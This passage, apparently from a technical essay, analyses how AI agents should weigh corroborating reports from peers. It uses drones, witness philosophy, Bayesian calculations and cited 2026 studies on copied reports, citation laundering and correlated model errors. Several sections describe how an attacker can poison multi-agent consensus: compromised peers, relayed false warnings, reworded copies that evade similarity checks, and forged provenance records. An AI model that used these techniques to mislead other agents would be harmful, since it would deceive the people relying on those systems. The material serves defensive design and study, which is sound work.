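Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses in court. They ask what justifies most people in becoming more confident in a story when two witnesses of doubtful reliability both tell it. Olsson (2002) argues in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that agreement makes a story more probable only if the witnesses are to some degree independent and each is at least slightly reliable.

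Olsson defines independence as the absence of any influence on a report except through the fact it describes. Once a drone knows whether there is a gas leak, learning what one peer reported should not change what it expects from another. This condition allows the likelihood ratios to be multiplied. Before the drone knows whether there is a leak, one independent report can still help it predict another. If two good drones fly over the same school, hearing that one has detected gas makes it more likely that the other has too, because both respond to the same leak.

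Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, show that the value of agreement depends on how independence is defined. If the crime itself screens two testimonies off from each other, which is Olsson's condition, their agreement raises the probability of guilt above what one testimony could achieve. Two testimonies that are independent in some other sense are not necessarily more trustworthy than one. Olsson's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Olsson likewise thinks that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without removing it.

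C. I. Lewis held that agreement between reports can increase their credibility but can't create it. Laurence BonJour replied that if enough independent witnesses agreed, truth-telling would eventually be the only available explanation, even if no single report had any credibility of its own. Olsson sides with Lewis, and the odds form shows why for witnesses who all make the same claim. A report with no credibility is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged.

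For the drones, the ratio falls to 1 when each peer has a 41% chance of being compromised. This figure is below one half because honest peers miss 30% of hazards, while compromised peers always report false ones. Above 41%, each report makes a hazard less likely, so raising the corroboration threshold lowers the probability that a hazard is real when the threshold is met.

Hudson (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*. If every conditionally independent result adds support, he argues, a scientist could push the support for a hypothesis to its upper limit by repeating one barely reliable experiment with trivial changes. He considers this absurd because scientists choose their methods much more carefully.

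The objection works against people who assume conditional independence without checking it. Repeated results can share a source of error whether or not the hypothesis is true, so Hudson is wrong that its truth is enough to make them independent. If a drone's sensor reacts to paint fumes as well as gas, ten readings in paint fumes will give ten agreeing errors, and knowing that there is no gas does not make those errors independent. Hudson himself suggests that overlooked common causes may explain the problem. His argument is therefore a good reason to check where reports come from, especially when several descend from one observation, but it doesn't undermine the update for reports that are independent.

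### How agreement restores trust

A report of something improbable usually makes the witness less credible. McGrew contrasts someone who says they met a neighbour walking a collie with someone who says the neighbour was walking an elephant. The second claim makes the listener doubt the speaker, but it also somewhat raises the probability that the neighbour was walking an elephant.

The drone example works the same way. Suppose the drone hears from its peers one at a time, and each reports a hazard at a building where the prior probability of a hazard is 1%. Before any reports, the first peer has a 90% chance of being honest. Its report lowers that chance to 6%, because false reports from compromised peers are much more common than true reports of rare hazards. The probability of a hazard rises from 1% to 6%. The two figures are equal because in this example only honest peers report real hazards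 and only compromised peers report false ones.

As the second through fifth peers agree, both probabilities rise to 29%, 72%, 94% and then 99%. The first peer ends up more trusted than it was at the start. Five independent peers are very unlikely to all be lying about the same building, so the best explanation is that the building has a hazard and all five are honest. McGrew describes agreement as a way to "give back" credibility that a single witness lost.

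Improbable claims still don't end up better supported than probable ones. If the prior were 10%, the same five reports would raise it to 99.9%. The exception is a claim that is improbable only because it is specific. McGrew's example is a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who is right 75% of the time. If the witness names ticket 1, the likelihood ratio is 297, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 99 wrong tickets, so the probability of naming ticket 1 by mistake is only 0.25/99. A formula of Condorcet's from 1783 would wrongly give a ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The ratio of 297 raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 1% to 75%. If a second independent witness also names it, the probability reaches 99.9%.

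Two drones that report a leak in the same room of a hundred-room school provide much stronger evidence than two that only report a leak somewhere in the school, because drones making honest mistakes would rarely pick the same room.

It can even be better to hear twice from one source than once from each of two. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or gives random readings that are positive with probability a. They prove that two positive readings from separate instruments give more support than two from the same one only if

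$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In one example, r and a are both 0.2. Two positive readings from one instrument raise a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. The single instrument gives stronger support because a faulty instrument would rarely give two positive readings in a row, so the second reading is good evidence that the instrument works.

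Unlike a broken instrument, which gives random readings, a compromised agent can send a false report whenever the attacker wants. McGrew makes a related objection to the model, that imperfect witnesses nearly always have some nonrandom relation to the truth, even when trying to avoid telling it. Setting a to 1 represents a source that always gives a positive report when it is unreliable. The left-hand side is then zero, so separate sources are always better. Repetition by one source adds nothing, because an unreliable source would have repeated itself anyway. Corroboration rules are right to require distinct peers when the danger is an attacker, but this can waste useful evidence when the danger is random error.

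### One attacker behind every report

Distinct peers help only if the attacker does not control all of them. Bovens and Hartmann's model of a single unreliable instrument can represent this case as well, with the attacker's whole group in the place of the instrument. Let c be the probability that one attacker controls all five peers and chooses to use them to report a false hazard. If there is no hazard, the drone's threshold is reached with probability at least c. If there is a hazard, the threshold is reached with probability at most 1. For any k up to five,

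$$\frac{P(\text{at least } k \text{ reports} \mid H)}{P(\text{at least } k \text{ reports} \mid \neg H)} \le \frac{1}{c}$$

If c is 0.1, meeting the threshold multiplies the odds by at most 10, so five agreeing reports raise a 1% prior to no more than 9%. When each peer had an independent 0.1 probability of being compromised, five agreeing reports raised the same prior to 99%.

Requiring more reports makes them weaker evidence of a hazard if the peers are either all honest or all controlled by an attacker who reports false hazards and keeps quiet about real ones. When a drone gets the number of reports it requires from its five peers, the probability of a hazard is 8.3% if it requires one, 7.1% if it requires three, and 1.5% if it requires all five. The attacker can easily meet any of these thresholds, but honest peers that each miss 30% of hazards rarely all report the same one. A unanimous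 vote is therefore stronger evidence of an attacker than a split vote, though an attacker who knew that the drone reasoned this way could have one or two peers stay silent.

Even a small chance of common control greatly limits how much agreement can raise the probability of a claim. If c is 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 100, so a claim with a 1% prior cannot rise much above 50%, however many peers agree. Three truly independent reports, at 6.3 each, would exceed that limit. In general, agreement can make a rare claim more likely than not only if the claim was initially at least about as likely as an attack that controls every peer.

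Specific details give no protection against collusion. Honest drones rarely make the same mistake about which room contains the leak, but colluding agents can all name the same room as easily as the same school. To get past the limit, the drone needs evidence that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as its own sensor or a peer on a separate system.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian consensus"

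Khan and colleagues' phrase "Bayesian consensus models" could refer to agents that each update their own probabilities based on what they hear, as the drone has done so far. If they all start from the same prior and receive the same evidence, they will reach the same probability without coordinating.

It could also refer to opinion pooling, in which agents share their probabilities and combine them into a group opinion, most simply by averaging. If every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with an average of its neighbours' opinions, a connected group will usually settle on one value.

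Suppose three drones each start with a 1% probability of a hazard, and each then gets separate evidence that multiplies its odds by 6.3. Each now puts the probability at 6%, so their average is also 6%. A drone that combined the evidence by Bayes' theorem, starting from the shared prior once and multiplying in each drone's evidence, would reach 72%. Averaging never goes above the most confident opinion in the group, so convergent evidence does not increase confidence in the way that Khan and colleagues describe.

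Averaging limits the harm one false report can do, but not by much when the claimed event is rare. If four drones put the probability at 1% and a compromised fifth reports 100%, the average rises to about 21%.

Majority corroboration is closer to individual updating, because agents exchange reports rather than probabilities, each makes its own decision, and agreement can move an agent from disbelief to action. The rule simplifies the Bayesian calculation by weighting every peer equally and using the same threshold regardless of the prior and the losses. Where those simplifications are roughly right, counting reports is an accurate substitute that takes less computation.

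Counting the reports is also preferable in practice to asking a language model to weigh them, because the model may give too little weight to its prior. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how models change their answers when a tool, a user or another agent suggests one. A Bayesian reasoner would add the new evidence to its full initial log-odds, giving its prior a weight of 1. In arithmetic problems, the nine models tested gave theirs a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65. A model that gave its prior a weight of 0.4 when judging hazard reports would treat a 1% prior as about 14%. Three reports and two silences would then raise its estimate to 87% instead of 30%.

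Kawada and Kellis also found that models often adopted suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In one set of logic problems, this happened in 93% to 100% of cases. A threshold that ordinary software enforces outside the model does not depend on the model acting on the results of its own checks.

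## When several reports trace back to one source

Ordinary software can reliably count how many peers have sent a report, but those reports may come from far fewer observations. Suppose drone 5 flies past the school, mistakes paint fumes for gas and reports a leak. Drones 6 and 7 pass the warning on in their own words, each with its own valid signature. Drone 8 now has reports from three distinct peers, which meets a threshold of three. No drone is compromised, but all three reports depend on one bad reading.

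With the figures from the five-peer example, three independent reports and no silences would raise the probability of a hazard from 1% to 72%. But drones 6 and 7 would have repeated drone 5's warning whether or not it was true, so their messages have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at the 6% it reached after drone 5's report.

An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose with one-shot poisoning if honest drones relay a warning before accepting it. The safety condition k ≥ f + 1 then gives no protection, because it assumes that only compromised agents send false reports.

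Malkhi and colleagues' replicas avoid this problem by relaying only what they have accepted. Language-model agents in a discussion don't follow such a rule. Yan and colleagues traced the agents' statements back to the original testimony and counted the steps. By the third round, among agents that relied on only one of the two key testimonies, the true one was on average 1.33 steps from its origin and the false one 2.66. In the runs where the liar left before the discussion began, 273 honest agents still cited the liar's testimony in the last round, and 197 adopted the liar's answer. An agent that counted senders at that point would often have counted several honest peers who were repeating the same lie.

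Language models that judge claims also treat copies as support. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of false claims about invented people after reading one report of each, and 71% after reading three reprints of the same report. For phi4, another small model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a reviewer may not help much. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material made the decision.

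### Why the reports alone cannot settle it

Bara proves that no rule can always separate copies from independent confirmation by looking only at the reports. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no. Two agents, each right with probability 0.7, both report yes. If the second agent copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the probability of yes is 0.70. If the two agents worked independently, it is

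$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.845$$

The receiving agent sees the same two messages whether the reports are independent or one copies the other, so a fixed rule must give the same probability in both cases. The best compromise is the midpoint between the two correct probabilities, about 0.77, which is wrong by 0.072 either way. Choosing an answer at random does no better on average. The gap between the correct probabilities widens as reports accumulate. Five agreeing reports justify a probability of 0.70 if four are copies, and 0.986 if all five are independent.

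The agent could still do well on average if it knew how often its peers copy one another. If half of all such pairs were copies, the right probability would be 0.75. But the agent would have to learn that rate from something other than the reports, and an attacker who knew the rate could send copies every time.

Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to what the agent already has, by analogy with Douceur's invented identities. Written in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the condition is

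$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

where Θ is the truth, R the reports already received and Z the new one. The definition makes no reference to who sent the report or how it is worded. An honest agent with its own identity sends an epistemic Sybil whenever it merely repeats what the recipient has already heard.

### What repeated readings of one source are worth

Reports after the first can still be useful when they all trace back to one source. Suppose a drone photographs the school roof through smoke, and several agents estimate from the picture how many people are up there. The photograph is their evidence root, the original observation on which all the reports are based. Each agent may misread it in its own way, so a second estimate can correct the first, but additional estimates can't reveal anything the smoke hid.

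Bara models this case with two sources of error:

$$E = \Theta + \varepsilon, \qquad R_i = E + \eta_i$$

Here Θ is the true number of people, E is the number the photograph seems to show, and Rᵢ is agent i's estimate. The photograph's error ε has variance σ², and each agent's reading error ηᵢ has variance ν². For now, we assume that the reading errors are independent of each other.

Averaging m estimates shrinks the reading errors but leaves the photograph's error untouched, so the average has variance σ² + ν²/m. Precision, a measure of how much an estimate tells us, is one divided by the variance:

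$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m} = \frac{m}{\nu^2 + m\sigma^2}$$

Now let v = σ² + ν² be the variance of a single estimate and r = σ²/v the share of it that comes from the photograph. This share is also the correlation between two agents' errors. The denominator equals v + (m − 1)σ², which gives

$$J_m = \frac{m}{v\,[1 + r(m-1)]}$$

A single estimate has precision 1/v, and m fully independent ones would have precision m/v. The m estimates from one photograph are therefore worth as much as

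$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + r(m-1)}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of reports. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one household or village, whose answers tend to be alike. As m grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Correlation (r) | 3 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | 32 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
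| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling limits what any rule can gain by waiting for more reports. If an agent wants the equivalent of three independent reports and the correlation is 0.5, it will never get them from this photograph, however many peers study it, so it needs a second one.

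Reading errors can also be correlated, for example because the agents run on the same model. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, r becomes

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

which is higher, so the ceiling is lower.

### One document read thirty-two times

Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to language models, mostly to one small model. In each call, the language model read short memos about a fictional company and estimated its total quarterly revenue. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second part's as a percentage of the first's, and a third part's as growth over the previous quarter, but didn't state the total. Each memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. The companies were fictional so that the language model could not know the answers from its training.

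A simple program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range contained it only 26.3% of the time. The additional estimates had made the range much narrower without making the combined estimate much more accurate, and the typical error was 5.5 times as large as the stated uncertainty.

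A second program used the shared-root formula to account for the estimates coming from one memo. Its range contained the true revenue 85% to 94% of the time, regardless of how many estimates it combined.

Bara next held the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the first program's range was right 40.0% of the time and the second's 86.0%. With 16 memos, one for each estimate, both were right 92.7% of the time, and their errors were the same size. So the first program failed because it treated reports that shared a memo as if each had its own, not because it had too many reports.

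The second program still fell short of 95% because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors, γ, at 0.72. Including γ in the formula raises r from 0.33 to 0.81, which makes the 32 readings equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, rather than the 2.8 given by the simpler formula. A third program that allowed for this correlation gave ranges that were right 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test the correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated γ from a separate set of companies.

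The experiment used one small model and one kind of synthetic document, so the value of 0.72 may not hold for other tasks. The pattern is likely more general, because any error that a source passes on to all its readers would produce it.

### Wording is a poor guide to ancestry

An obvious defence is to count similar reports as one. Bara tested this on 200 more fictional companies, with four reports on each that came either from one memo or from four different memos. A program replaced the explanation in each report with text from prepared templates, which made the explanations look either alike or different but left the estimates unchanged. A clustering program then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

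Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara also tried every cutoff for how similar two explanations had to be to count as copies. Where wording and ancestry conflicted, every cutoff either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

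Bara designed the templates to mislead, so these figures don't show how often similarity would fail in ordinary use. Careless copies often look alike, and a similarity check would catch some of them. But an attacker with a language model can reword a message with almost no effort, and rewording may make the message more persuasive as well as harder to catch. When *Copies Are Not Confirmations* allowed judges to answer "unsure", Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and all of them after three differently worded reports. A similarity check could also discard independent evidence, because honest drones that each detect the same leak may send nearly identical messages.

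### Counting evidence roots instead of senders

The remedy is to attach provenance to each report, meaning a record of where it came from and through whom it passed, and to count only reports with separate evidence roots. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a formal version of the rule for agents with long-term memory. Let Rᵤ and Rᵥ be the sets of recognised roots behind two reports. The reports are independent only if

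$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_v \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

The first two conditions are easy to overlook, but without them the rule would treat two reports with no recorded roots as independent, because they have no root in common.

Under this rule, drone 8 traces all three reports it has received to drone 5's reading, counts them as one, and keeps waiting. If drone 9 then reports a reading from its own sensor, the count rises to two.

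Reports that draw on several roots are harder to count. Suppose one report rests on readings A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on C and D. The agent can count the first and third because they share no readings, but it cannot add the second, which overlaps with both. Counting this way restores the safety condition, with f now the maximum number of false roots. If an agent has f + 1 reports and no two of them share a root, at least one rests entirely on genuine roots. This assumes that relaying agents cannot alter a report on its way, which signatures on the original readings can ensure.

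*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) applies a similar check to robots that work alongside people. Before the robot acts, separate modules assess the spoken instruction, the geometry of the scene and the risk. In 2,400 test cases, all three modules confidently supported the same wrong action, but the geometry and risk modules had both relied on one description of the scene. The check required three separate lines of evidence and there were only two, so the robot asked for confirmation every time. With the check turned off, it accepted all 2,400 wrong actions. These cases were built to trigger the check, so they show that it works as designed but not how often the problem arises. When the same assessments came with a record listing three separate origins, the check allowed the wrong action.

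He and Yu's own test is also small. They wrote 24 cases by hand, and 19 of them gave the agent a chance to make an unsupported statement. Their rules let none of the 19 through without a qualification and still allowed all five supported statements. A simpler rule that only labelled each item with its source let 18 of the 19 through. The test checked the logic of the rules on structured data, without a language model reading or writing any text.

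### What a provenance record can miss

Counting roots is only as reliable as the record of them. A compromised drone can claim that a relayed warning came from its own sensor, and if the record is just text, the drone can also invent readings from several sensors. Bara points out that an agent can multiply evidence roots, just as it can multiply identities, unless something limits who can create them. Each drone's sensor could sign its readings with a key that the drone's software cannot use, so a hijacked drone could not invent readings from other sensors. Uncompromised agents may also have a reason to hide that they copied a report, because they gain influence if independent reports carry more weight. Bara leaves open how to reward agents for admitting that they copied.

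The record of a report's sources is often missing. A summary may leave out its sources, or a web page may repeat a claim without a link. If the agent treats such a report as independent, anyone can make a copied report count as independent support by deleting its citation. If the agent follows He and Yu and refuses to count the report, it may ignore real witnesses and miss a true warning. The safer choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as does the threshold.

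Even a complete and honest record can't rule out a hidden common cause. If two drones fly through the same paint fumes and make the same error, the record will show a separate root for each. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) illustrates how hard such causes are to exclude. It borrows from the study of hadith, the sayings attributed to Muhammad, where scholars grade the chain of people who passed each saying on. Its program gives credit for agreement only when two chains share no narrator, upstream source or family of AI models. The program gave no credit in eight control cases where corroboration should not have counted. But it scored two physics textbooks as fully independent because they had different authors, publishers, decades and upstream sources. Textbook authors usually learn the subject from earlier textbooks, and an error that both books inherited would not appear in either chain.

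Sources that look separate can also depend on the same system. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) examines how a program can confirm where a software package came from. Three records can support the answer: the entry in the package registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a link back from the code repository. About 16% of packages seem to have all three. But in every case, GitHub's automated build service produced the build record, and the link back was also stored on GitHub. An attacker who compromised one repository could forge both, so these packages had at most two independent sources.

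The same study found that only a minority of decisions had independent corroboration. At most about 15% of payment decisions had several candidate witnesses. Under strict root counting, an agent would therefore wait indefinitely in most cases, unless it could also accept a single source it has good reason to trust.

When an agent suspects a hidden connection between reports but cannot measure it, Bara suggests borrowing from engineers who combine estimates from several sensors. One of their methods, covariance intersection, avoids understating the uncertainty, however correlated the estimates are. The equivalent corroboration rule counts the whole suspect group as one report, which loses some information but protects against overconfidence.

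### Do research agents follow the citations?

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models can trace reports to their origin without special software, at the step where a research agent writes an answer from pages it has found. The researchers invented 100 claims, such as the founding year of a fictional town, so that no model could already know the answers. For each claim, a model read five web pages that all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post or a work of satire. For 96 of the claims, a second version had at least two independent primary records. Jiao and colleagues use the term "citation laundering" for cases where a model presents a claim from the weak-source version as established.

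Seven of the twelve models, all available in mid-2026, did this for between 29% and 96% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini was the worst. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did it for at most 5%. They still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims, so they were not simply rejecting most claims. Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the laundered answers explicitly cited agreement between several sources.

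The low rates did not establish that five of the models were following citations, because the wording of the weak sources also made them suspect. A reader can doubt a forum post whose writer admits to guessing without checking who cited whom. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 new pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages traced back to one origin or two. The table shows how many of the 100 claims some of the models called established.

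| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three clearly responded to the links. Sonnet and Haiku, which had almost never laundered a claim in the first test, now accepted most of the claims with a single origin. The second test is more relevant to security, because an attacker has no reason to describe a planted claim as a guess. A newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also followed the links, accepting 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two, so the ability is not limited to one or two companies. Opus was cautious, but it also rejected half of the claims that had two origins.

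Many of the other models could identify a weak source when asked but did not take the weakness into account in their answers. GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak-source cases, but when it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. With its own label attached to the summary, it called only three established. Showing a model the structure of the citations was less effective than telling it what kind of source the claim rested on. GPT-4o-mini still called 22 of 30 claims established when it had a complete list of which page cited which, and none when it was told the kind of source.

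It may help to trace the sources once and pass on the conclusion. When Claude Opus labelled each claim's sources and four cheaper models wrote answers from its summary and label, they accepted none of 400 weak-source claims and all 384 well-supported ones. The cheaper models followed the label, so they also repeated its mistakes. When a weaker labeller wrongly marked 41 claims as independently supported, the four models accepted them in 159 of 164 cases.

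In every LaunderBench scenario, the pages show which other pages they cite. Real pages often do not, and Jiao and colleagues did not test that case. A system would then have to use dates, quotations and similar wording to guess who copied whom, with all the problems that Bara found.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Telling a model in its prompt to count each source once is the simplest remedy, but Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that it can make the model's answers worse. They created 2,976 small problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer. Two independent sources gave three reports each, and every report was right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source, which they write as δ. At δ = 0, a source's three reports err independently despite sharing a label, while at δ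 = 1 they are always identical.

The problems are simple enough that Shao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability for each one. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. It also shows the correct probability of yes when all six reports are yes and both answers were equally likely at the start.

| Correlation within a source (δ) | Value of three agreeing reports | Correct probability | Counting each source once |
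|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 78% |

Counting each source once is exactly right only when its reports are copies. When they err separately, the rule discards four of six useful reports. The effective-number formula comes closer, giving 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows. Its values are slightly too high here because Bara derived it for numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, and these reports are yes or no.

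Four model configurations solved the problems with and without the instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The prompt also gave them the error rates and the correlation. Shao and colleagues scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in every problem, and at δ = 0 their average error rose by 0.044, about a third of the error even a perfect reasoner would make in predicting the hidden answer. This increase shrank as the correlation rose and disappeared at δ = 1.

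Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, treating three identical reports as worth 2.9 independent ones at δ = 1. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 when reports erred separately and lowered it by the same amount when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability. At δ = 0, the instruction reduced its error by 0.014, even though its answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems. In 164 of those, the rule's answer was the starting probability. Checking only whether a model obeyed would therefore have misled an operator, because the instruction harmed Opus and Sol, which followed it, and helped Luna, which mostly did not.

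Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which told the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid counting them too much or too little. This note never raised the average error of any of the four configurations by more than 0.0002. But it did less to correct overcounting, and at δ = 1 it cut Haiku's error by only 0.003.

Real agents will rarely be given the correlation as exactly as these models were. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had matched it in all 998.

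None of these problems included an attacker, who could make every report from a hijacked drone false at once. To guard against this without wasting honest repeat readings, an agent can let them raise its estimated probability of a leak but count each drone only once towards the corroboration threshold. Using only the earliest report from each source would be a poor way to represent that source if an attacker can influence the order in which messages arrive. Taking the majority of each source's reports is less vulnerable to this, and in Shao and colleagues' calculations it was also more accurate whenever the reports were not exact copies.

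## When agents are wrong together because their models are alike

Tracing reports to separate evidence roots does not catch every shared mistake. Suppose three drones fly past the school on a cold morning, when steam is coming from the heating vents. Each takes its own photograph and asks a language model whether the picture shows a gas leak. All three use the same model, which mistakes the steam for gas, so all three report a leak. As with the paint fumes, the provenance records correctly show separate roots, even though the three errors have the same cause.

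Three different models might have disagreed about the steam, depending on how much they had in common. Companies train models on overlapping text and often start from the same base model, a general-purpose model that they then train further. They also use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, random errors would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On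 the other, with 349 models, random errors would match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42% of the time.

When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average models. These are associations, so they don't establish how much any one cause contributes. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to give those. A weak model makes all sorts of mistakes, but a strong one may fail mainly on questions with a plausible wrong answer, which other strong models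 are then likely to give too.

A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so any two drones that both misjudge whether there is gas will agree. For such claims, the relevant measure is how often models err on the same cases.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the effective-number formula, the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five are equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the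 number above about 2.6.

All nine agents were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single agent was right on 71.8%.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and for 22 of them fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. On a different task with definite right answers, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, it was worth 1.99.

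Changing the instructions did not help either. Rewording the question or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the figure, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### A ceiling on voting

However an agent combines its peers' answers, it can't choose the right one if no peer has given it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns this into a limit on every rule that picks one of the models' answers, including a majority vote. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, then

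$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta$$

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, so β, the share of problems that every model got wrong, was 5.2%, and no vote among their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

A majority vote usually scores well below this ceiling, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

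Under a corroboration rule, an agent acts on a wrong answer when enough models give that same answer. If the models are all wrong but their answers differ, no claim reaches the threshold and the agent does nothing. Chen's β counts cases where all the models are wrong, whether or not they agree.

The ceiling also depends on whether models choose from options or write their own answers. In one set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all the models got wrong. When models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. If a large group of models has options to choose from, at least one will usually guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make joint failure look rarer than it would be among agents that write their own reports.

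### What a threshold of three out of five is worth

Kohli measured three judges as equivalent to 1.69 independent ones on average. In the five-peer example, each independent report multiplied the odds of a hazard by 6.3, so three reports with no silences raised a 1% prior to 72%. If three reports are equivalent to only 1.69 independent ones, they multiply the odds by about 22 (6.3^1.69) and raise the probability to only 18%.

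This translation is approximate because the effective number describes the variance of an average, while false action depends on how often several agents are wrong in the same case. Chen proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure.

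The same problem affects the drones. Suppose no peer is compromised, each has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting gas at a safe building, and the correlation between any two peers' errors is 0.39, as among Kohli's judges. The table gives the chance of false action for two of the many patterns that fit these figures. In the first, all five peers give the same answer 39% of the time and answer independently otherwise. In the second, some safe buildings look more like hazards than others, and the peers err independently at any given building. (The chance of error varies between buildings according to a beta distribution.)

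| Reports required out of 5 | Independent errors | Sometimes one shared answer | Some buildings more misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 29% | 24% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.9% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.9% | 1.4% |

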